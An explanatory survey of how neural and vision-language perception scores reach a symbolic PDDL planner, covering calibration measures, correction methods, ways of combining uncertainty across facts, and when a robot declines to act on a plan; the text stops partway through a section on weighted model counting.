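# Planning on uncertain perception: how confidence scores reach a symbolic planner and when the system should refuse to act

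## From camera image to symbolic plan

Planning on uncertain perception is a problem in robotics and artificial intelligence that arises when a robot uses a neural network to interpret camera images and a symbolic planner to choose its actions. The network, trained on example images, judges which facts hold in the scene, such as that the cupboard is open or that the mug is on the counter, and gives each fact a confidence score from 0 to 1. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from those facts to a goal, but it can only use facts that are either true or false. Researchers study how to carry the uncertainty in the scores into the plan, and when the robot should refuse to act because the uncertainty is too high.

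Take a robot that must put a clean mug into a cupboard. Its perception reports five facts, with scores made up here for illustration:

| Fact | Confidence score | Action that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| hand empty | 0.99 | pick up the mug |
| mug on counter | 0.97 | pick up the mug |
| mug clean | 0.85 | place it in the cupboard |
| cupboard open | 0.90 | place it in the cupboard |
| shelf clear | 0.92 | place it in the cupboard |

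Every score is fairly high, but none is 1. Whether the scores are high enough to start moving depends partly on how the planner uses the facts.

### Facts, actions and goals

A predicate is a property or relation that can be true or false of objects, such as "open" or "on". Applying a predicate to particular objects gives a fact, such as "the cupboard is open". Planning papers also call a fact a ground predicate, a proposition or a fluent. A state assigns true or false to every fact. Five facts allow 2^5 = 32 states, and each additional fact doubles the number.

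Most planners still describe actions much as Nilsson and Fikes did in *STRIPS* (1970), a design for a robot that had to navigate and rearrange objects. Each action has a name, preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can take it) and effects. The effects are an add list of facts that become true and a delete list of facts that stop being true. Any fact on neither list stays as it was. Without this convention, an earlier system that treated planning as theorem proving needed explicit statements for everything an action leaves unchanged, for instance that objects stay put when the robot drives past them.

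The usual notation today is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. In PDDL, the action that finishes the mug task could look like this:

```
(:action place-in
  :parameters   (?m - mug  ?c - cupboard)
  :precondition (and (holding ?m) (clean ?m)
                     (open ?c) (shelf-clear ?c))
  :effect       (and (in ?m ?c) (hand-empty)
                     (not (holding ?m))
                     (not (shelf-clear ?c))))
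```

The names with question marks are slots that the planner fills with actual objects. The effects marked "not" form the delete list. The designer made "clean" a precondition, so no valid plan can put a dirty mug away.

A PDDL task consists of a domain, which holds the predicates and actions, and a problem, which holds the objects, the initial state and the goal. *PDDL-ART* (2026) defines a plan as a sequence of actions in which each action is executable in the state that the earlier ones produce, and the final state satisfies the goal. If no such sequence exists, the planner returns failure.

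For the mug, the goal is in(mug, cupboard) and the plan has two steps. The action pick-up(mug) needs an empty hand and a mug on the counter. It deletes both facts and adds holding(mug). The four preconditions of place-in(mug, cupboard) are then satisfied, and that action adds the goal. Three of those preconditions came from the camera, and the fourth, holding(mug), came from the planner's own model of what picking up does. Both actions change only the planner's description of the world. Nilsson and Fikes already separated the operator, which the planner applies to that description, from the routine that moves the robot.

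### Where the scores come from

One way to obtain a score is to train a classifier for the predicates. *Grounding Predicates through Actions* (Migimatsu and Bohg, 2021) describes a network that takes an image and boxes around the relevant objects, and outputs a probability for each predicate. The order of the boxes matters, so "spoon in cup" and "cup in spoon" get separate probabilities.

Labeling the data takes the most work in such training, and Migimatsu and Bohg derived their labels from the planning domain. If a video is tagged "picking up a cup", the preconditions and effects of picking up determine that the cup is out of the hand at the start and in it at the end. They estimated four working days to label some 133,000 videos this way, compared with 690 for equivalent labels by hand.

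The trained network's F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases detected, was 0.92 over the whole test set, but it was 0.89 for "in", 0.62 for "on" and 0.58 for "open". When the network classified something as open, it was right 63% of the time, and it detected 54% of the things that were open. A robot that handles mugs and cupboards needs all three predicates. The classifier, trained only on videos of people, still worked well enough to drive a real robot that cleared fruit off a table, with the whole loop from image to plan running ten times a second.

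Classifiers trained for one narrow setting can do far better. Ajith and Chamzas (2026), in *STRIPS-WM*, trained one on images of a table-setting task with 101 recognised arrangements. In simulation, it identified the facts correctly every time, and 99.7% of the time after they shifted the camera and disturbed the robot's grip and aim. But when a slip left an object between two expected positions, an arrangement outside the 101, the classifier's output became unreliable and the robot could not recover.

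The newer route skips the special training and puts the question to a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and answers in text. The system turns open(cupboard) into "Is the cupboard open?" and sends it along with the image. Before a VLM produces a word it computes a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment) it might produce next. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and rescale them to sum to 1:

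$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words. The rescaled score for "Yes" is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90, the figure for the cupboard in the mug task. Probabilities of 0.09 for "Yes" and 0.01 for "No" would also give 0.90, so the score doesn't show whether the model put most of its probability on other words.

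Objects the camera cannot see pose another problem. If a closed door hides the shelf, the model still answers the question "Is the shelf clear?" Azran and Keren therefore allow an empty value when the image holds too little evidence. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) give the model a third possible answer, "null", and record 0.5 when it is the most likely. They argue that VLMs are trained mostly on questions the image can answer, so the models can't be expected to express appropriate uncertainty about things outside it.

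Some facts can come from sources other than images. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar et al., 2025) represents each predicate as a short piece of Python code. The code for "holding" queries a VLM, while the code for "gripper open" reads the robot's joint sensors. The 0.99 on "hand empty" could naturally come from such a sensor reading. Other predicates compute their value from simpler ones. For example, a block is on a plate if it lies directly on the plate or on another block that is on the plate.

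Liang and colleagues state that no VLM is fully accurate, even on a question as simple as whether the robot is holding a jug. The robot's arm may hide the handle, for example. To improve accuracy, they print an identifying number on each object in the image and add the previous action, image and answer to the question. It helps to include, for instance, that the robot has just tried to pick up the jug. But this presumably risks making a wrong answer at one step part of the evidence at the next.

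### Writing the plan or supplying the facts

A VLM could also write the plan itself, given the image, the goal and a list of available actions. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese et al., 2025) calls this arrangement VLM-as-planner and compares it with VLM-as-grounder, in which the VLM only answers yes/no questions about facts and a conventional planner, Fast Downward, does the planning. The grounder system checks an action's preconditions before executing it and its effects afterwards. If an answer does not match what the planner's model predicts, the system queries the VLM again about all the visible facts and makes a new plan.

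The *ViPlan* benchmark compares the two arrangements on the same tasks, 75 in a world of coloured blocks and 75 in a simulated household. Across five open models, the grounders solved an average of 46% of the block tasks and the direct planners 9%. The order reversed in the household, where the grounders solved 5% and the direct planners 34%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 showed the same reversal. Models have improved considerably since, so the reversal matters more than the exact percentages.

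One of Merler and colleagues' checks complicates the household result, which at first looks bad for grounding. They had one of the models write plans from a blank image instead of the camera image. Its success rate stayed at 24% in the household but fell from 16% to 4% in the blocks world. So at least that model was basing its household plans on the task text and general knowledge of where things go in a house, not on the image. That knowledge helps only when the house is arranged in the usual way.

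The grounders failed because a household episode can require up to 120 judgements about facts, and one wrong judgement can corrupt the state the planner works from. Even the strongest models stayed below 90% accuracy on "open", "next to" and "reachable".

The grounder arrangement makes doubt about a plan easier to trace, an advantage that success rates do not measure. Each confidence score belongs to a named fact, and the preconditions show which actions depend on that fact. If the mug ends up in the wrong place, an engineer can find the misread fact. If the score for "mug clean" is low, the system can work out that this affects putting the mug away but not picking it up. A plan written directly by a VLM does not come with scored facts and preconditions, so doubt about it is much harder to trace to anything in the scene.

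### No place for 0.90

The planner cannot use the scores directly, because a PDDL initial state makes every fact either true or false. In practice the problem file lists only the true facts, and the planner treats any unlisted fact as false. This is the closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter formalised for databases. It works for a railway timetable, where an unlisted train doesn't run, because someone made sure the timetable was complete. Nobody has made sure that a camera image shows everything, so a fact may be missing from the list only because a door blocked the view.

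Under the open-world assumption, as Migimatsu and Bohg describe it, a state lists the facts known to be true and the facts known to be false, and all other facts are unknown. They use this assumption to label their training videos, but PDDL follows the closed-world rule.

So the system has to convert each score before planning starts. Ajith and Chamzas round every probability to 0 or 1 and then run an ordinary search. Other systems never expose a score. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), each predicate comes with a classifier that returns true or false. With a threshold of 0.5, the mug robot's five facts all become true, and the planner returns the same two steps as it would if every score were 1.00.

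Raising the threshold to 0.95 leaves only "hand empty" and "mug on counter" on the list. The closed-world assumption then makes the other three facts false, so the planner starts from an occupied shelf, a dirty mug and a closed cupboard, even though the network scored "open" at 0.90. If the domain has no action for washing, the planner returns failure.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a robotics thesis, describes the threshold as a decision about the interface that "does not make an uncertain estimate certain". It adds that a score between 0 and 1 is not automatically a calibrated probability, meaning one that matches how often such judgements are right.

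How much the lost information matters depends on the error. *SkillWrapper* (2025) notes that symbolic planning is so rigid that flipping the value of a single predicate can make it fail. In *ViPlan*, the planner reached a dead end when the VLM wrongly rejected a precondition, and the robot kept attempting an action it could not perform when the VLM wrongly accepted one. The simulator blocked those attempts and left the scene unchanged, but in a real kitchen they could cause damage. Azran and Keren imagine a robot putting away groceries, with a score of 0.60 that the top shelf is clear and 0.95 for the bottom shelf. If both scores are rounded to "clear", the planner has no reason to prefer either shelf. It may choose the top shelf for the milk, and the robot then knocks a glass jar to the floor.

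Checking more often helps up to a point. The system in *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026) evaluates all its predicate classifiers before planning and again after each skill, to decide whether to replan. That can catch a cupboard door that has swung shut, but it comes too late to help with the jar.

### Proceed, look again, ask or stop

A classical planner returns either a plan or failure, and failure means only that no sequence of actions leads from the listed facts to the goal. Neither result indicates how reliable those facts are, so the decision not to trust a plan has to come from a part of the system that still has the confidence scores.

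The system has four options. It can proceed and have the robot pick up the mug. It can move the camera to see into the mug or along the edge of the cupboard door, which takes a few seconds and may not help if the light is poor. It can ask a person, "Is this mug clean?", which will probably get a better answer than a second photograph but requires someone's attention. Or it can stop and leave the mug on the counter. The last three are refusals, meaning that the system does not execute the plan because confidence is too low. The options also change as the task goes on, since stopping after pick-up(mug) leaves the robot holding the mug instead of leaving it on the counter.

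## What a confidence score means

A rule such as "proceed only if every score is above 0.8" is useful only if a score of 0.8 corresponds to a known chance of being correct. The way a neural network computes its output does not guarantee this. A network can learn to tell open cupboards from closed ones and still produce scores that are much too high or too low.

### Calibration and accuracy

Let C be the score that the perception module gives a fact, and let Y be 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false. The module is perfectly calibrated if

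$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

If confidence scores are calibrated, 90% of the facts scored 0.90 are true, and so are 10% of those scored 0.10. The cupboard in front of the robot is either open or closed, and a score of 0.90 for "open" only describes how often cupboards with that score are open.

Accuracy is the share of facts that the module gets right after its scores are rounded to true or false. A module can be calibrated without being accurate, or accurate without being calibrated. Suppose half of a hundred cupboards are open. A module that scores every cupboard 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but gives the robot no information about which ones are open. Another module scores each open cupboard 0.7 and each closed one 0.3. It is always right after rounding, but it is badly calibrated because all of the cupboards it scores 0.7 are open, not 70%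 of them. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot would refuse to use any of the open cupboards.

Azran and colleagues also call a VLM "weakly calibrated" if it always gives the correct answer more probability than the wrong one, by at least some fixed margin. This differs from calibration. A calibrated module is wrong on one in ten of the facts it scores 0.90, whereas a weakly calibrated one would never score "the cupboard is open" above 0.5 when the cupboard is closed.

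### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers sort the scored facts into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of facts that are true. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of facts in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share true}_m - \text{average score}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of facts, M the number of bins and n_m the number of facts in bin m. Take a hundred made-up facts in three bins:

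| Score | Facts | Average score | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.50 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 to 0.89 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 and above | 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.00 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.085. The 0.85 score for "mug clean" falls into the middle bin, where the gap is 20 points, rather than the eight or nine an engineer might expect from the ECE alone.

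Errors can also cancel inside a bin. If a module gives a score of 0.80 to each of ten cupboards being open and ten mugs being clean, and all ten cupboards are open but only six of the mugs are clean, then 16 of the 20 facts are true and the gap is zero. The scores are still too low for the cupboards and too high for the mugs. Computing the error separately for each predicate is therefore worthwhile if there are enough labelled facts.

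The Brier score, often used alongside the ECE, is the average squared difference between score and outcome, where lower is better. It depends on both calibration and how well the scores separate true facts from false ones. In the cupboard example, the module that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. The one that outputs 0.7 and 0.3 has an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.09, so the two measures rank the modules in opposite orders.

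### When most facts are false

A scene with ten objects has 90 ordered pairs that could stand in the relation "on", but only a handful do. A module can therefore achieve a good average just by judging the easy false facts correctly.

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, Wu and Yu (2025) trained a network to score relations between objects in simulated tabletop scenes, as input for a planner. Its overall accuracy of 0.88 and expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.073 over roughly 10,000 predictions look good, but its F1 score for "on" was 0.52. When the network reported that one object was on another, it was right 48% of the time, and it found 56% of the true cases. The relation accounted for only 1,923 of 426,222 samples, less than half a percent, so it could hardly affect the overall accuracy. In the example scenes that Wu and Yu show, only about a fifth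 of the possible facts are true, so a module that always answered "false" would get about 80% of them right.

The same thing happens to the ECE. Suppose a module scores 950 facts at 0.02, of which 2% are true, and 50 facts at 0.90, of which half are true. The ECE is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, which is excellent. But the planner builds its plans mostly on the 50 facts that scored 0.90, and half of those are false.

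Averages can also hide the opposite problem, a model that answers yes too readily. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026), the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B answered yes/no questions about what two people with different maps had in common. When it was shown both maps, its ECE was 0.174 overall, but 0.094 where the right answer was yes and 0.403 where it was no. Some gap is unavoidable, because even a calibrated model is sometimes wrong when it answers yes, and grouping by the right answer puts all those mistakes in the "no" group. A robot doesn't have the right answer in advance, so grouping by the model's answer would be more useful for it.

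### Three ways to get 0.5

A score of 0.5 for "cupboard open" can have different causes. The door may be in view but the kitchen too dark to tell whether it is open, or the cupboard may be behind the robot. The network may also never have learned to answer the question, just as a classifier whose training images contained only clean mugs has no basis for judging "mug clean".

The right response depends on why the robot is uncertain. If the kitchen is dark, more light or a closer look helps. If the cupboard is behind the robot, it has to turn around. If the classifier has never seen a dirty mug, neither helps, and someone has to retrain it or tell the robot whether the mug is dirty. Nothing forces the network to output 0.5 when it has no basis for an answer, and it may just as well output 0.95.

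Azran and colleagues let the VLM answer "null" when an object, such as a cupboard behind the robot, is out of view, because the VLM can't be relied on to split its probability evenly between "true" and "false" in that case. They record 0.5 only if "null" is the most likely answer. Otherwise they ignore it and rescale the other two probabilities to sum to 1.

Recording a "null" answer as 0.5 leaves the existing estimate unchanged when the robot combines several looks. Azran and colleagues combine looks by multiplying odds, where the odds of a fact are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A cupboard scored 0.90 has odds of 9. If the robot turns away and the VLM returns "null", the recorded 0.5 has odds of 1, so the estimate stays at 0.90. If the VLM had instead returned 0.20 for the out-of-view cupboard, the odds would have dropped to 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 and the estimate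 to 0.69.

However, a small change in the probabilities can greatly change the recorded score. With probabilities of 0.49 for "true", 0.01 for "false" and 0.50 for "null", the system records 0.5. If 0.01 moves from "null" to "true", it records 0.50 / 0.51 = 0.98, even though the model still assigns a probability of 0.49 to not being able to tell. The recorded 0.5 also looks the same as a 0.5 from a dark image. To choose between turning around and switching on a light, a system would have to store the "null" separately.

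### Reading a score or asking for one

A system can get a confidence score from a VLM in two common ways. It can read the probability of the answer words, as in the yes/no formula above, or prompt the model to output a number, such as "90% sure".

Reading probabilities takes some care. A model may spread its probability over "Yes", "yes" and "YES", so *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) adds up the spellings before comparing yes with no. *CLOSE* (2026), a method for catching objects that a VLM wrongly mentions in captions, does the same. Many of CLOSE's scores with Qwen3-VL-8B came out as exactly 1 at ordinary numerical precision and could not be ranked until the system computed them with more digits. When a model reasons before answering, its first word is part of the reasoning, so the chest radiography study had to leave one such model out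 of its confidence analysis. Some companies do not release the probabilities.

Stated confidence is easier to get, but it can be nearly constant. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two small VLMs on 100 food photographs, each with four possible labels, and on versions of the photographs degraded in six ways at three strengths. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. SmolVLM produced a usable number in only one of five pilot attempts.

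Ferdous compared the signals using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On clean photographs, Qwen2-VL's answer-word probabilities reached 0.92 and its stated confidence 0.49, but the model got only one of the 100 photographs wrong, so both figures depend on that single error. Strong glare gives a better test because the model made 13 errors. There the word probabilities reached 0.91 and stated confidence 0.69, with slightly overlapping uncertainty ranges. The word probabilities are therefore probably the better signal for this model, though the size of their advantage is uncertain.

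We cannot assume this holds for all models and prompts. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five text-only language models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its probability. The answer-word probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the text clearly reversed which signal ranked the answers better. Such differences may partly explain why earlier comparisons disagree. A robotics team that rewords "Is the cupboard open?" should therefore measure calibration again.

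### Stated confidence and the model's own reasoning

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that writes out its reasoning before stating a confidence bases the number on that reasoning. The tests used Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, along with versions trained using *VL-Calibration* (2026), a method that teaches a model to state separate confidences for what it saw and how it reasoned.

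In the first experiment, they replaced parts of the model's written response with different text and checked whether its confidence changed. They counted it as practically unchanged if the distributions of confidence before and after differed by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 4-billion-parameter model on four sets of maths problems, this happened in the following share of cases:

| Part replaced | Original model | After calibration training |
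|---|---|---|
| description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| final answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

A model can be right to give two different descriptions the same confidence, since both may be equally good. So Yang and colleagues also built pairs in which one version was correct and the other contained a single planted error. Across ten benchmarks, the original 4-billion-parameter model gave the correct version only 0.059 more confidence on average, and the trained model gave it 0.053 more. For the larger model, the difference fell from 0.084 to 0.065 after training.

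Next they hid the response from the model while it stated its confidence. Hiding up to three quarters of the response lowered confidence a little, but when they hid all of it, confidence went back up. They also compared the model's confidence just before and just after places where it had written something like "wait" or "let me recheck". Confidence moved by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of these places for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one, with no consistent drop in either.

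The training clearly improved the usual measures, cutting the average ECE from 0.432 to 0.116 in the smaller model and from 0.402 to 0.081 in the larger one, and raising the AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.77 in both. So the trained confidence does contain information about which answers are right, but that information doesn't seem to come from the written reasoning. It presumably comes from the question and the image, for example from how hard the problem looks. The benchmarks are mostly maths and the models are small, so the result may not carry over to a large model answering a short question about a mug. But the result is still a reason not to treat a stated confidence of 0.85 as the outcome of the checks the model has just described.

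### Scores for whole tasks

Much recent robotics work on calibration concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that turn images and an instruction directly into motor commands. VLAs have no list of facts, and their confidence scores refer to the success of the whole task. A score of 0.70 for "put the mug away" therefore does not show whether the problem is the dirty mug or the closed door. However, the methods for correcting these scores also apply to scores for single facts.

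Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied four VLAs in simulation, with 500 trials for each set of tasks. Their confidence score was the average probability the model gave to its chosen motor commands. This score was usually most reliable about halfway through a task and often became less reliable near the end. The model can still assign a high probability to its next movement after the robot has made a mistake, such as knocking over a bottle.

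Their simplest fix is a prompt ensemble. Another language model rephrases the instruction 20 ways ("grab the mug", "lift the cup"), and the system averages the confidence scores for these versions. The robot still acts on the original wording. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) in five of six settings, by up to about 40%.

The other repair is Platt scaling, which feeds each raw score c through a curve with two adjustable numbers:

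$$g(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha c + \beta)}}$$

Engineers fit α and β to past cases with known outcomes. With α = 4 and β = −2.5, a raw 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a raw 0.60 becomes 0.475. Zollo and Zemel found that calibration differed by up to a factor of two between the parts of a motor command, such as turning the wrist and closing the gripper. Fitting a separate curve to each part, rather than a single curve to all of them, reduced the ECE by almost 20% in some cases. For a module that scores facts, the natural equivalent would be one curve for "open" and another for "clean".

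As long as α is positive, a single curve never changes the order of the scores, so it can't help a module tell good cases from bad ones. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared several confidence methods for a VLA that succeeded about 91% of the time. The method with the lowest ECE, 0.017, gave every trial the success rate from past trials, so its AUROC for detecting failures was 0.5, which is chance. The paper's own method measures how closely the robot's situation resembles successful demonstrations and then applies Platt scaling. It had a higher ECE, 0.062, but an AUROC of 0.876. On a real robot arm, over 151 trials of three tasks, its ECE averaged 0.10 and ranged from 0.05 for putting a toy duck into a cooker to 0.16 for folding a towel.

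Training the VLA itself to produce better confidence scores may reduce how often the robot succeeds at its tasks. *CalVLA* (2026) used task outcomes to train the model and detected failures better than several methods that left the model unchanged, but the robot's average success rate fell.

### Why calibration does not travel

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, which depend on where the robot is. If engineers calibrate the module in kitchens where half the cupboards are open, a score of 0.90 means that the image is nine times as likely to come from an open cupboard as from a closed one. In a home where nine out of ten cupboards are shut, the odds that a cupboard is open are 1 to 9 before the robot looks. Multiplying those odds by nine makes them even. The module still gives the same image a score of 0.90, but only half of the cupboards with that score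 are open.

The images can change too. When Ferdous cut the brightness of the food photographs to 15% and added noise, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below chance, but its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its answer-word probabilities by 0.06. Ferdous also fitted a correction to the clean photographs, where the model had been slightly underconfident, so the correction raised its scores. This reduced the ECE on clean photographs from 0.090 to 0.002 but increased it on the dark, noisy ones from 0.650 to 0.756, because the scores there were already far too high. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before running the model instead of relying on a confidence threshold afterwards.

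Huang and colleagues report good results on versions of their simulated tasks with altered lighting, camera position and objects, but they refitted the Platt curve for each altered set. Refitting requires labelled successes and failures from the new setting, which a robot new to a kitchen does not have. Zollo and Zemel ran all their trials in simulation, mostly on familiar tasks, and warn against treating a low ECE in one setting as a general guarantee. For the mug robot, someone would have to label a few hundred facts in the kitchen where it works, including closed cupboards and dirty mugs, and check again after a change of lighting, prompt or model.

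## How doubt about several facts combines

The mug plan works only if all five facts are true, and a slip during execution could still make it fail. Calibration concerns one fact at a time, so even if all five scores are perfectly calibrated, the chance that every fact holds can lie anywhere between 0.63 and 0.85.

### Multiplying the scores

Two facts are independent, given the image, if learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. The probability that both are true is then the product of their probabilities. For the mug:

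$$0.99 \times 0.97 \times 0.85 \times 0.90 \times 0.92 \approx 0.676$$

So the robot would start from at least one false fact about one time in three, although no score is below 0.85. A rule that only checks whether every score exceeds 0.8 would accept this plan.

The product shrinks quickly as a plan needs more facts. With twenty facts at 0.95 each, it is 0.36. Merler and colleagues saw the same pattern in their blocks world, where most models did well on single judgements but solved far fewer tasks as tasks required more correct judgements. Their household tasks can require 120 judgements. A model that got each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 120 right in 30% of episodes.

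It matters which facts go into the product. Wu and Yu apply the rule to the whole state. They define the doubt about a fact with score p as u = 1 − max(p, 1 − p), the chance that rounding the score gives the wrong answer, and the doubt about the state as

$$U = 1 - \prod_{i}(1 - u_i)$$

The example scenes contain 408 possible facts. If the doubt about each were only 0.01, U would be 0.98, even for a plan that depends on just five of them. A robot that refused to act because of this value would hardly ever move, so the product should cover only the facts the plan needs.

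### Bounds that need no independence

If the mug's five scores are perfectly calibrated, then in 100 scenes with those scores the hand is full in 1, the mug is missing from the counter in 3, the mug is dirty in 15, the cupboard is closed in 10 and the shelf is occupied in 8. In the worst case, no two of these faults occur in the same scene, so 1 + 3 + 15 + 10 + 8 = 37 scenes have a fault and 63 have none. In the best case, all the other faults occur in the 15 scenes with a dirty mug, so 85 scenes have none.

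The same reasoning works for any set of facts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)\Bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{all true}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

These are the Fréchet bounds. The lower bound follows from the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The upper bound holds because the facts can't all be true more often than the least likely one is true. No tighter bounds are possible without information about how the facts depend on each other.

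The probability rises towards 0.85 if the faults tend to occur together, and falls towards 0.63 if one fault makes the others less likely. The independent value of 0.676 is much closer to the lower bound because small independent faults rarely coincide. When a plan is short and its scores are high, multiplying them is therefore already fairly cautious. For twenty facts at 0.95, the bounds are 0 and 0.95, which give almost no information.

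The bounds can still settle some decisions. If the robot needs a probability of at least 0.60 that all its facts are right, it can proceed with the mug however the errors are related. If it needs 0.90, it should refuse. The relationship between the errors matters only for requirements between 0.63 and 0.85. These conclusions assume that the scores are correct. If the 0.85 for "mug clean" should really be 0.60, the lower bound drops to 0.38.

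### One mistake, several false facts

If the robot mistakes a bowl for the mug, its answers about "mug on counter" and "mug clean" both describe the bowl, so both can be wrong at once. *Object-Centric Representation Learning for Enhanced 3D Semantic Scene Graph Prediction* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) looks for this effect in models that label the objects in 3D scans and the relations between them. For one model, VL-SAT, it reports relation errors of 8% when both objects were identified correctly, 13% when one was wrong and 19% when both were wrong. The paper describes these figures as shares of all errors, but they add up to only 40%, so they are presumably error rates.

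Closely related predicates also fail together. In one of the real-robot experiments in *SkillWrapper*, "gripper empty" and "holding" caused all the planning failures, and they failed at almost the same time. A robot that misjudges what is in its hand will usually get both wrong. If a plan needs "hand empty" and "not holding the mug", each at 0.90, multiplying them gives 0.81, which counts nearly the same doubt twice. The chance that both are true is probably close to 0.90.

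Bad lighting can affect every fact in the image. Suppose the light is good in 80% of scenes, where the module is right about each of two facts with probability 0.98, and dim in the other 20%, where it is right with probability 0.58. Averaged over all scenes, each fact comes out at 0.90, so the product is 0.81. But if the errors are independent once the light is fixed, the chance that both are right is

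$$0.8 \times 0.98^2 + 0.2 \times 0.58^2 \approx 0.84$$

The product is slightly too low on average but far too high in dim light, where the chance is only 0.34. A brightness check would therefore help this robot more than a better estimate of the correlation. The problem would mostly disappear if the scores fell far enough in dim light, but they hardly changed in Ferdous's tests with darkened photographs.

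### Removing impossible states

Some facts exclude each other. The mug can't be on the counter and in the sink at the same time, and on(A,B) rules out clear(B) because a block with another block on it isn't clear. A VLM that answers one question at a time may still give both facts in such a pair a high score.

Azran and Keren call independence "likely violated in practice", but start by assuming it because it makes the probability of any single state easy to compute. They then set the probability of every impossible state to zero and divide the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. Azran and colleagues do the same in their planner. Many of the constraints that rule out impossible states can come from the planning software Fast Downward, which analyses the PDDL file and finds groups of facts of which at most one can be true.

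Take the 0.97 for "mug on counter" and suppose the VLM also gives "mug in sink" 0.40:

| Counter | Sink | Product | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.388 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.582 | 0.951 |
| false | true | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| false | false | 0.018 | 0.029 |

The probabilities of the three possible states sum to 0.612, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The probability that the mug is in the sink falls from 0.40 to 0.02. The probability that it is on the counter also falls slightly, from 0.97 to 0.951, because the mug was on the counter in the impossible state. This second drop lowers the probability that all five of the plan's facts hold from 0.676 to 0.663.

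### Does independence overstate doubt?

A system that multiplies its confidence scores as if the facts were independent overstates its uncertainty when errors have a common cause, as in the lighting example, but not in general. Wu and Yu remark that the independence assumption gives an upper bound on uncertainty, and that the actual uncertainty is typically lower. Their own example of dependent facts, on(A,B) and clear(B), is a counterexample to that bound.

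If both facts have probability 0.3, the module judges both false (some other block is on B). The two facts can never be true together, so the probability that one of them is true, making a judgement wrong, is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.60. This is the doubt. If the facts were independent, both judgements would be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the doubt would be 0.51.

Assuming independence can understate doubt whether the scores are correct probabilities or only raw scores. If they are raw scores, one could argue that the system should remove the impossible state, in which both facts are true, and renormalise. With two scores of 0.3, the probability that both facts are false then becomes 0.49 / 0.91 = 0.54, and the doubt falls from 0.51 to 0.46, as Wu and Yu would expect. With two scores of 0.7, the independence formula again gives a doubt of 0.51, but this is the doubt about the impossible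 state. After renormalising, the two most probable remaining states each have a probability of only 0.21 / 0.51 = 0.41, so the doubt is 0.59 whichever of them the system picks. If the scores are correct probabilities, the sum of the individual doubts is always an upper bound on the combined doubt.

Wu and Yu's own measure for dependent facts has a worse problem, because it can be zero when the facts are uncertain. The measure adds up the conditional entropy of each fact, which is the uncertainty that would remain if the linked facts were known. Suppose the mug is the only thing the robot could be holding, and "hand empty" and "holding mug" both have probability 0.5. Knowing either fact settles the other, so both conditional entropies are zero and so is the total, even though the robot is as likely to be holding the mug as not.

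### Weighted model counting

Multiplying works for a list of facts that must all be true, but many conditions contain an "or". Suppose the robot may also hang the mug, if it is clean, on a hook that is free with probability 0.80. Ignoring the hand and the counter, the cupboard is an option with probability 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.704 and the hook with probability 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. Treating the two options as independent gives a chance of 1 − 0.296 × 0.32 = 0.905 that at least one is available. This is too high, because both options need a clean mug and the mug is clean with probability 0.85.

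Weighted model counting avoids the mistake. It goes through every possible world w, meaning every assignment of true and false to the facts, and adds up the probabilities of the worlds in which the formula φ is true:

$$P(\varphi) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\varphi(w)$$

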